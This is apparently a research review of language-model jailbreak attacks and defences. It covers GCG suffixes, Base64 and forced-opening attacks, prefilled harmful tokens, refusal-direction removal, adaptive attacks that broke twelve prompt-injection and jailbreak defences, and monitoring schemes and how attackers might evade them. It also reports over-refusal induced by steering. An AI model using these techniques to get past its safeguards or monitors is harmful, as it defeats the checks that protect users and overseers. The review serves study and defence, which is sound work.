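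### Filtering and rewriting prompts

A GCG suffix usually looks like gibberish, and a language model can measure this. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the *log-perplexity* of a text is the average surprise per token:

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that each token of an ordinary request has probability 0.1 and each token of a suffix has probability 0.00001. The request then scores 2.3 and the suffix 11.5, but a prompt with twenty tokens of each scores only 6.9. A filter that examines ten tokens at a time will still find a stretch that scores 11.5, however long the request is.

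Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any plain AdvBench request. The filter then caught practically every suffix on five open chatbots. For an adaptive attack, they added perplexity to GCG's loss:

(1 − α) · L(target) + α · L(perplexity)

Carlini and Wagner had beaten image detectors with a combined objective of this kind with little added difficulty. GCG could not satisfy both parts of the objective. As α, the weight on fluency, grew, the suffixes became more fluent but stopped working. The most successful version used ten-token suffixes, which made the model comply 52% of the time and passed the ten-token filter 32% of the time.

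The filter also rejected about 9% of harmless requests on average, and 15% when the probabilities came from Vicuna. It works only on gibberish. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), which proposes a different defence, notes that perplexity filters easily isolate GCG prompts but are less effective against other attacks.

In the paraphrasing defence, ChatGPT rewrote each prompt before the target model saw it, and usually dropped the suffix. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without a suffix. On Alpaca, another open model, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without the suffix. Paraphrasing removes the attack, but the model still needs refusal training. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by about 10%. An attacker who knows which paraphraser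 is used can get around the defence. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, the team found an input that made it return ten adversarial tokens unchanged.

A milder defence keeps the text but splits some tokens into smaller pieces, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". This reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it also raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, which suggests that Vicuna's refusal training worked less well on unfamiliar tokens.

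Adversarial training did worst. Jain and colleagues trained on harmful prompts written by people, because generating fresh suffixes at every training step would have taken too much compute. GCG still succeeded 95% or 96% of the time. When they also trained the model away from the harmful answers in the dataset, it kept repeating the same token and became unusable.

The team concluded that filters and paraphrasing worked better for text than expected from image research, largely because text optimisers were weak. They added that better optimisers could quickly change this, but might never appear.

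### Random edits and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing to prompts. They had noticed that GCG suffixes are fragile. When they replaced 10% of a suffix's characters at random, its success rate fell below 1%. Their defence uses this as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and judge whether each reply complies with a harmful request.
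3. Take a majority vote, and return one of the replies that agrees with it.

Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. With two copies, its success rate fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six, it fell below 1% on both.

Robey and colleagues also calculated the probability that the vote stops an attack. If a randomly edited copy defeats the attack with probability α, then

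P(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

With ten copies, the vote defeats the attack 99.4% of the time when α is 0.8 but only 37% of the time when α is 0.4, so voting helps only if most copies already defeat the attack.

To calculate α, the team assumed that a suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning it stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. This makes the guarantee much weaker than Cohen's radius for images, which covers every change below a certain length, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The SmoothLLM formula covers only suffixes that fail after k edits, so an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

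The SmoothLLM team did try an adaptive attack. GCG needs a gradient, and SmoothLLM's random character edits do not provide one, so the team attacked a substitute that smooths over tokens and then used the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. Those suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones.

But this tested only suffixes, and a readable jailbreak keeps its meaning when a few letters change. PAIR, for example, uses a language model to rewrite a request in ordinary language until the target complies. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

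Changing more characters makes ordinary questions harder to understand. With 20 copies of each question and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) criticises character edits partly for this reason and proposes edits that preserve meaning.

### Training against suffixes and internal states

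By early 2024 at least nine different test procedures for automated attacks were in use. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the length of the reply shown to the judge could by itself change a success rate by up to 30%. They built a common benchmark with 510 harmful behaviours and a fixed judge, and used it to test 18 attacks on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked well on all the models. Within the six model families they compared, size made no difference to robustness, although earlier work had suggested that larger models would be harder to attack.

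Mazeika's team also found an affordable way to use GCG in adversarial training. On one high-end graphics processor, GCG takes about 20 minutes to build a single suffix for a model with seven billion weights. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and keeps improving them as the model changes. At each training step, the software draws eight prompts from the pool, runs five steps of GCG on each, and updates the model to lower the sum of

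−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(refusal | x)

and the usual loss on harmless conversations. Here t is the affirmative opening that GCG tries to produce, and x is the attacked prompt. The first term makes that opening less likely and the second makes a refusal more likely. To keep the attacks varied, the software resets a fifth of the pool every 50 steps. Building eight new suffixes for each of the 500 training steps would have taken over 1,300 processor-hours. R2D2 took 128 in total.

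GCG succeeded on 5.9% of behaviours against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The gain was smaller against PAIR and other attacks that do not resemble GCG. On a test of general conversation, the model scored 6.0, while a comparable model without this training scored 6.5.

HarmBench's most successful attack on R2D2 succeeded 61% of the time. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one format, a request followed by a suffix. A differently structured prompt succeeded 90% of the time, and adding a random search raised this to 100%. The new prompt was less effective on Llama 2, so it exploited something specific to R2D2.

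*Latent adversarial training* avoids searching over tokens. As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into lists of numbers, called activations. The developer changes these numbers directly and trains the model to behave well anyway:

minimise over θ the average, over prompts x, of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h(x) + δ) ]

where h(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer. Activations vary continuously, so projected gradient descent works on them as it does on pixels. The limit ε returns as well, but no longer describes what an attacker can do. Some activations within the limit may correspond to no possible prompt, and a jailbreak may produce activations outside it.

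Andy Zou, the first author of the GCG paper, led the work on *circuit breakers* (2024), which also target activations. Training alters the activations that go with harmful output so that the model cannot continue producing it, even if an attack has prevented a refusal. The advantage is that the developer doesn't have to anticipate each way of asking. But detectors for adversarial images had also relied on signs inside the network, and adaptive attacks had defeated them. Attacks also defeated circuit breakers in the October 2025 tests described below.

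### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Nicholas Carlini gave the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, hosted by FAR AI. It probably dates from 2024, since he mentions the four years since a 2020 paper. He told the alignment researchers in the audience that he had come as "the ghost of Christmas yet to come", to show them what their field might look like in ten years.

Carlini demonstrated the problem on an image defence from a leading security conference that year. The defended classifier got 92% of normal pictures right, but when he ran the paper's own attack, accuracy rose to about 100% on the pictures tested. This meant the attack was searching in the wrong direction. He changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

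To answer the objection that he had picked a weak paper, Carlini also showed the best results on CIFAR-10. If the 2020 trend had continued, accuracy under attack would have reached about 90% by the time of his talk. Instead, progress had levelled off despite over nine thousand papers on a task that any five-year-old can do, though the top leaderboard score still rose slightly between 2023 and 2024.

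Carlini therefore advised alignment researchers not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, because solving it would require solving adversarial examples too. He was concerned about accidents as well as malicious users. He argued that if a determined adversary cannot make a model behave in a certain way, the model is unlikely to do so by chance.

He thought text defences would be harder to evaluate than image defences. An image attack only has to cause a wrong label, and gradient descent searches for one efficiently. Nobody has a formula that gives 1 when a reply contains bomb instructions and 0 otherwise, and an optimiser would need a smooth version of it. GCG's affirmative opening is a usable substitute, but if the attack fails to produce that opening, there may still be another way to get the harmful answer. The search also has to run over discrete tokens.

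Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, because an image classifier takes about a million continuous numbers as input, while a prompt has perhaps a thousand words, each chosen from about a hundred thousand tokens. But he said he could test an image defence in two days, and he doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

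### Robustness without a limit on the attacker

Two papers from February 2025 developed these worries. The first was *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Florian Tramèr. It explains why the limit ε does not carry over to jailbreaks. The correct label for a picture depends on what it shows, so if an attacker may replace a cat with a dog, "dog" becomes the right answer. Researchers therefore needed a limit that kept the original label correct. A chatbot should withhold bomb instructions whatever the prompt looks like, so the task sets no such limit.

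A certified radius is meaningless without a distance from an original input. Rando and colleagues saw little hope for principled defences while both the attacker's goal and the space of attacks remained undefined. They described latent adversarial training and SmoothLLM as ad hoc methods whose security nobody can quantify.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, pointed out that evaluators had also lost a useful check from image research. If an attack on an image model fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, the attack must be broken. Attackers on chatbots can already change the prompt without limit, yet automated attacks often fail unless people put in considerable manual work. Evaluators can therefore no longer tell from a failed attack whether the model is robust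 or the attack is weak.

Schwinn and colleagues proposed tests with a known answer, such as a model trained to reveal a key only when it receives a particular input. Carlini's team had also designed their GPT-2 tests, built in June 2023, to have known answers. Schwinn and colleagues also suggested narrow goals that are easy to score, such as whether a model uses a slur when told to.

Judges based on language models can also make a defence look better or worse than it is. Rando and colleagues noted that a defence could use the evaluators' judge to block every reply the judge would mark as harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score, even if the judge had wrongly passed some harmful replies as safe. Robey's team found that a heavily edited prompt often led the model to say that the question contained unrelated words, and several judges counted this harmless reply as a jailbreak.

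Rando and colleagues discussed the more hopeful view that a chatbot's task may be simpler than a classifier's, because a classifier must label every picture correctly, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in all circumstances. They replied that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the model must never say. They accepted that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but saw little improvement in the worst case.

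Schwinn and colleagues acknowledged an objection to their own proposal, which was that narrow text benchmarks could be misleading. Image researchers had spent years on a similarly narrow problem, and defences that did well on it failed against simple changes of colour. In text, people had recently found that small changes of grammar or tone could jailbreak most leading models, which automated attacks had not revealed. Schwinn's team also thought that defenders have an advantage in text that they lacked with images, because a separate classifier can judge the meaning of a request or an answer.

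Schwinn and colleagues made one prediction that soon failed. In image research, outsiders had broken more than 50 published defences with adaptive attacks. The group thought this was unlikely to happen again with language models, because the attacks required too many resources for most researchers and few would have the incentive to run them.

### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

Eight months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke or badly weakened twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Several members of Nasr and Carlini's team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so Schwinn's team may have been right about the resources required.

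Ten of the twelve defences are meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message that an AI system reads while working for a user. The other two, RPO and circuit breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks.

All the attacks follow the same loop. They propose candidate prompts, score how well each one works, keep the promising ones and use them to produce the next batch. The team did this in four ways:

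- **Gradients:** GCG, which they used only against RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model writes a prompt, sees the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. The team ran 32 such sessions per example and updated the attacking model's weights to favour what had worked.
- **Search:** a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, in a process modelled on evolution.
- **People:** more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

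For each defence, the team chose the automated method they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% (96% with GCG) |
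| Circuit breakers | Alters activations linked to harmful output | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injection | All cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | All cases tested |
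| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The results for MetaSecAlign show how misleading a fixed test can be. The reported attack success rate was 2% for the standard attacks in a benchmark for AI agents, but the adaptive search reached 96% on the same benchmark. In the MELON test, the attacking program did better once the team told it how the defence worked, and this advantage is the usual reason for adaptive testing.

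Human attackers did better still. As a group, they succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours people somewhat, because it combines the results of hundreds of participants and compares them with those of one program. In image research, by contrast, gradient descent had outperformed human attackers.

GCG played only a small part. Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommended methods that rewrite whole passages. This partly answers the question Jain's team raised in 2023. The better optimisers that arrived were language models, and many of the prompts they wrote looked harmless enough to get past a detector.

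Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defences to cover different techniques, not as a random sample, and the benchmarks vary, so the percentages do not rank the defences. The attackers also had generous access. For example, they saw a detector's confidence score after each attempt to evade it. The team conceded that detectors are still useful against casual attackers.

Jain and colleagues thought that a defence was valuable if it greatly increased the resources an attack needed. Nasr and colleagues gave this less weight, arguing that a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors isn't secure in the sense that a cipher is. They did not try to measure how much each defence increased the resources needed, so their results don't show whether some would deter an attacker with little money or patience.

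Training on a fixed collection of attacks failed on text, as it had on images. The team drew the lesson from Mądry's min-max training that only searching for new attacks as the model changes had produced real robustness, and only to the kinds of attack included in the search. R2D2, for example, resisted GCG because GCG ran inside its training loop, but it failed when the attacker changed the format. Data Sentinel's developers had also used a min-max objective, but a new kind of attack still defeated it. The principle carries over to text, but nobody has an equivalent for prompts of ε, which specified the image changes that the inner search had to cover.

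Adaptive evaluation has carried over more easily, and some developers now use it in their own tests. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model for each target. The attacker gets 40 attempts at each of 85 harmful behaviours, in eight sessions of five rounds. A behaviour counts as broken if any attempt succeeds.

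## What the attacks showed about how refusal training works (2023 to 2026)

Researchers also used the attacks to study alignment training. When a model refuses a request in one form but answers it in another, they can compare the two to learn what the training did and did not cover.

### Conflicting aims and missing coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which came out in the same month as the GCG paper, made such comparisons with hand-written prompts on commercial chatbots. It proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

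They called the first *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. One of their attacks told the model to begin its reply with an eager, harmless-looking phrase. Declining to write the phrase goes against the model's instruction training, but once the model has written it, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 complied with 7 of 32 harmful requests under this attack, compared with 2 when the required opening was only "Hello!" and 1 with no attack.

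The second reason was *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can follow requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and his co-authors tried Base64, a standard code that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 of the 32 encoded requests, and Claude v1.3 gave them to 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave only 1, because it mostly could not read the code.

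More capable models can therefore be easier to attack in some ways, and Wei and colleagues did not expect scale to solve either problem. The conflict between aims is part of the training. For example, the KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point works against any safety training that would move it far away. They concluded that safeguards must be about as capable as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

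Training a model against known attacks did not protect it from others. Every role-play attack in the study failed on Claude v1.3, apparently because Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on the model.

The team could not see these models' weights or training data, and described their evidence as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls their explanation a "prominent hypothesis". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that attacks combining several techniques support the second reason.

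### The first few tokens

Researchers can compare an open model before and after alignment training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama 2 and Gemma models with seven billion weights. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

The opening words of a refusal have a large effect even without alignment training. Base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For base Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models learn from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so alignment training can make a model look safe just by making the first words of a refusal likely. Qi and colleagues compared this shortcut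 to reward hacking.

To find out whether real alignment training had taken the shortcut, they measured how much it had changed the model at each position in a reply. They paired each harmful request x with a harmful answer y from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and computed

Dₖ = KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

Here π is a model's probabilities for the next token, given the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The two models differed greatly on the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

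This explains why GCG's affirmative opening works. In the made-up lighthouse example, "Sure" was the only unlikely token of the target, so nearly all a suffix had to do was make that token likely. Qi's team also tested the idea without a suffix, by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer. The Llama 2 chat model then gave harmful answers in 42.1% of cases when supplied with 5 tokens and 57.0% when supplied with 40.

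The likely cause is in the training data. People who write example answers do not start with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. When developers instead score the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it gets almost no penalty for what it would write there.

Qi and his co-authors therefore wrote the missing examples, 256 training items that each contained a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learned to refuse at once half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also trained it to keep its old answers to harmless requests. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded on the Llama 2 chat model.

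| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the team's 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied settings for random sampling, the team's 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little quality on ordinary requests. The new training nearly stopped the attack it imitated, but GCG still succeeded almost one time in five. GCG's true success rate may be higher, because an adaptive attacker could target a longer stretch of the harmful answer than its opening.

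In another experiment, fine-tuning the Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers to 88.9%. When researchers penalised changes to the model's first five output tokens during the same fine-tuning, the rate was 4.6%.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages also helps suppress unsafe text later in a reply. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method, averaged over three models. Shallow refusal therefore seems to result from particular training methods, and developers can reduce it.

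### A direction for refusal

A model settles much of its response before it writes the first token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this in the activations of 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded its activations at the *template tokens*, which the chat application adds between the user's message and the reply, and computed

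r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

The result r is a list of numbers that defines a direction in the space of possible activations. Each combination of layer and template token gives one candidate. The team tested the candidates on other instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing other behaviour least.

Adding the direction r to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Erasing the activations' component along r made models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Both interventions changed behaviour, so r is more than a by-product of refusal.

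The team then used r to examine how an adversarial suffix affected the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations had a large component along r when the instructions were alone or with random text. With the suffix, the activations resembled those for harmless instructions.

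The cause lay in the *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to r normally drew on the harmful instruction, but they drew on the suffix when it was present. Arditi and colleagues warned that this analysis covered only one model and one suffix. They also did not know what r represents, which could just as easily be "harm" or "danger" as refusal.

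*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the template tokens that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. Removing those template tokens reduced Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a model's internal signal of harm can survive a jailbreak that suppresses its refusal.

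The signal also persists well into a harmful reply. Partway through a reply, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserted the marker that opens the model's turn. The activations at that marker distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the replies got longer. So even when refusal is shallow, the model's activations still indicate that a reply is harmful, but this has little effect on what the model writes after the first few tokens.

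Refusal probably involves more than a single direction, however. *Minionese* also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks a model cannot do. Yet adding any of these directions had a similar effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Arditi's direction may work so well because it captures something that many kinds of refusal share.

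### How a suffix crowds out the request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested whether the effect on attention holds for suffixes in general. They used GCG to build 1,200 suffixes on a Gemma model with two billion weights, optimizing each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

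To trace the suffix's influence, researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention to the suffix from each later part of the text, one part at a time. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed when they blocked it from the template tokens just before the reply. Blocking it from other parts made the jailbreaks fail only occasionally.

That result could mean only that the suffix no longer produced the word "Sure", so the team wrote an affirmative opening into the reply and repeated the test. For most suffixes, blocking the template tokens still made more than 60% of the jailbreaks fail. A GCG suffix therefore does more than force an affirmative opening, even though the search optimizes only for that.

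They next measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix. If Y is the total output in a layer and Yₛ is the suffix's contribution, the suffix's *dominance* is

D = (Yₛ · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The dominance scores of all earlier parts of the text add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other text in the same position, including hand-written jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed very little.

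Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. The correlation was 0.55 in one of the later layers, and the pattern held even among failed jailbreaks. This suggests that a suffix can be universal because it outweighs the request at the point where the model would normally begin a refusal, which makes the exact wording of the request matter less.

Ben-Tov and colleagues checked their explanation by weakening the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to the template tokens. GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma and to 24% on a Llama 3.1 model, while scores on tests of ordinary ability fell by about two points at most. They used ready-made suffixes, so an attack adapted to this change might succeed more often. Their analysis covers only GCG, and most of it covers only one small model.

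### Interference between features

Szegedy's team had found adversarial examples for every image network they studied, which suggests a cause more general than any one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed superposition as the cause, an explanation that could apply to both images and text.

Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each *feature*, such as a shape or a topic, as a direction in its activations. A layer with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles. If most features are inactive on any given input, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap a little. This is called *superposition*, and its cost is that each active feature also produces a faint false signal for others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and overlaps with feature j by εᵢ, the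 total false signal for j is

Σᵢ aᵢ εᵢ

Few features are active on ordinary inputs, so this sum stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features, each in the direction that increases the sum, much as an attacker on a linear classifier combines tiny changes to thousands of pixels.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had shown that when superposition formed in very small networks, they became more than three times as vulnerable to attack. Gorton and Lewis tested the reverse on toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 numbers, and found that adversarial training reduced superposition.

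Nobody knows the true features of a full-sized network, so the researchers measured feature overlap indirectly in an image classifier called ResNet18. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that tries to reconstruct activations from a few features at a time. It reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, which suggests that their features overlapped less. Pictures altered with projected gradient descent also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last part of the classifier as normal pictures did.

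The theory offers a physical explanation for the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, in which an adversarial change would activate useful features in combinations that make no sense to people. But Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real classifier, so they could not say how much of the classifier's vulnerability is due to superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a similar argument, also using toy models.

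No one has yet tested either account directly on jailbreaks. Each token of a suffix might push slightly against the refusal direction, but the evidence from Ben-Tov's team concerns attention and does not show that such small pushes add up. If superposition is the main cause, making a network more robust necessarily limits what it can represent, because it must store fewer overlapping features. That would fit the finding that robust image classifiers are less accurate on normal pictures.

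### Models that reason before they answer

All the work on activations requires access to a model's weights, so it covers open models, most of them small. Arditi's team tested models with up to 72 billion weights, but the other language-model experiments described here mostly used models with 8 billion or fewer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied Arditi's method to two newer 8-billion-weight models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

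Reasoning models differ more, because they write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied a reasoning model with 8 billion weights on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They found a refusal direction as Arditi's team had, and shifted the model's activations away from refusal while keeping, removing or replacing the chain of thought.

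| Chain of thought | Activations shifted | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Newly written during the shift | Yes | 94% |
| Newly written during the shift | No | 48% |

The original reasoning helped the model refuse even when Yang and colleagues shifted its activations away from refusal. Reasoning written during the shift made the model less likely to refuse, and about half of that effect remained after they stopped shifting the activations. Refusal in this model therefore depends partly on the activation direction and partly on the written reasoning. They did not test which parts of the reasoning caused these effects.

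In other reasoning models, the text seems to protect less well. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that many poorly aligned reasoning models keep a strong internal refusal signal while they reason, then lose it abruptly at the last tokens before the answer. The researchers traced part of the loss to a small set of attention heads. When they trained on only the examples with the steepest drop, 1.7% of the usual safety data, safety improved about as much as with the full set. Ben-Tov's team also found the effect of GCG suffixes at the tokens just before the answer, although the two studies looked at different failures.

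### Broken refusal and bad goals

A jailbroken chatbot does what its user wants, so the attacks provide little evidence about the model's own goals. An attack that suppresses refusal may get a dangerous answer from a model with no harmful aims, and a model that has such aims might refuse every dangerous request a tester sends.

The closest evidence on this comes from Arditi and colleagues, who checked what else changed when a model could no longer use the refusal direction. In the largest model of each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. In preliminary experiments, they found no change in the models' conversational personality.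 Refusal in these models seems fairly separate from the rest of their behaviour, so a failure to refuse is weak evidence about how they otherwise behave.

The result from Qi and colleagues concerns only refusal, but it may matter more for goals. Developers rewarded safe answers, and a change in the first few tokens was enough to earn the reward. Ordinary tests did not reveal how little training had changed the later tokens. Training for honesty or good goals could produce a similarly shallow change, but these experiments did not test either.

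## Whether preventing catastrophic misuse needs robust models (December 2023 to 2026)

In December 2023 the AI safety researcher Aidan O'Gara argued that the danger of someone jailbreaking a model to build a weapon was reason enough to treat robustness research as safety work. Gleave and McLean had defended the research mainly because AI systems might learn to exploit the models that train and check them. O'Gara's argument applies even to a chatbot with no harmful goals.

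### The case for robust refusal

O'Gara's first premise was that misuse of AI could cause a catastrophe, most plausibly through biological weapons. Students in an MIT class had used a jailbreak to get chatbots to discuss potential pandemic pathogens. He conceded that 2023 models lacked key information about such weapons and might be no more useful than a textbook or a search engine. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the US Congress that he expected this to change within two to three years.

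O'Gara's second premise was that models do not refuse reliably. GCG's suffixes had almost always failed on Claude 2, but he also cited an automated attack by Shah and colleagues that succeeded on 61.0% of requests to that model. The same attack raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5%.

After ten years of broken image defences, O'Gara expected no quick solution. He still thought progress was possible, because researchers had studied text less than images and because a company that runs a chatbot can watch for suspicious users and block them. He concluded that robustness deserved more researchers and more money.

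The argument assumes that malicious people can get access to the most dangerous models and that these models are *closed*, meaning that users can send them requests but cannot download their weights. O'Gara also recommended removing hazardous material from training data, holding companies liable for harm and improving biosecurity. In the discussion that followed, he said that robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the research by people focused on AI safety. He expected the number of these people to grow greatly, perhaps to ten thousand within the decade, and wanted the field to have enough worthwhile topics for them.

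### Greenblatt's alternative

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with nearly all of this, but thought a company could prevent catastrophic misuse with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2. He replied in a comment, which became Redwood's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. His plan covers models that customers use through an *API*, an interface that passes their requests to the company's computers.

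For biological weapons, he assumed that a small team without top experts would need a great deal of advice, probably hundreds of requests. The company would take these steps:

1. Remove biology data, especially on viruses, from the main model's training data, and check that the model knows little about the subject.
2. Offer a second model that has this knowledge, at a higher price and only to customers who prove their identity, for example with a passport.
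3. Run several different monitoring models on the second model's traffic. Some would see only the request and others only the answer, so that an attacker has to fool all of them without seeing how they react.
4. Have biology experts read the most suspicious requests, perhaps 1% of the total.
5. Permanently ban anyone who seeks help with a weapon or attempts a jailbreak, and report the weapon seekers to the FBI.

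The monitors do not have to be very reliable, because one detection is enough. If they catch each dangerous request with probability q, and the attacker needs n requests, then

P(caught before finishing) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Greenblatt's example uses q = 0.05 and n = 100, which gives 99.4%. He assumed the monitors would achieve this while sending only 0.1% of all requests to human reviewers.

The result depends heavily on the number of requests and on q, the chance of detecting each one. Greenblatt acknowledged that a few very good answers might be enough for some attackers. If attackers needed only ten requests, the company would catch only 40% of them. The formula also assumes that each request has an independent chance of detection, whereas a jailbreak that fools the monitors once may fool them every time. If such a jailbreak lowers q to 0.001, a hundred requests lead to detection less than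 one time in ten. Greenblatt answered that an attacker who risks a ban at each attempt cannot keep experimenting until something works. Because an attacker could still practise on a copy of the system built from open models, Greenblatt wanted the company's own testers to try that too.

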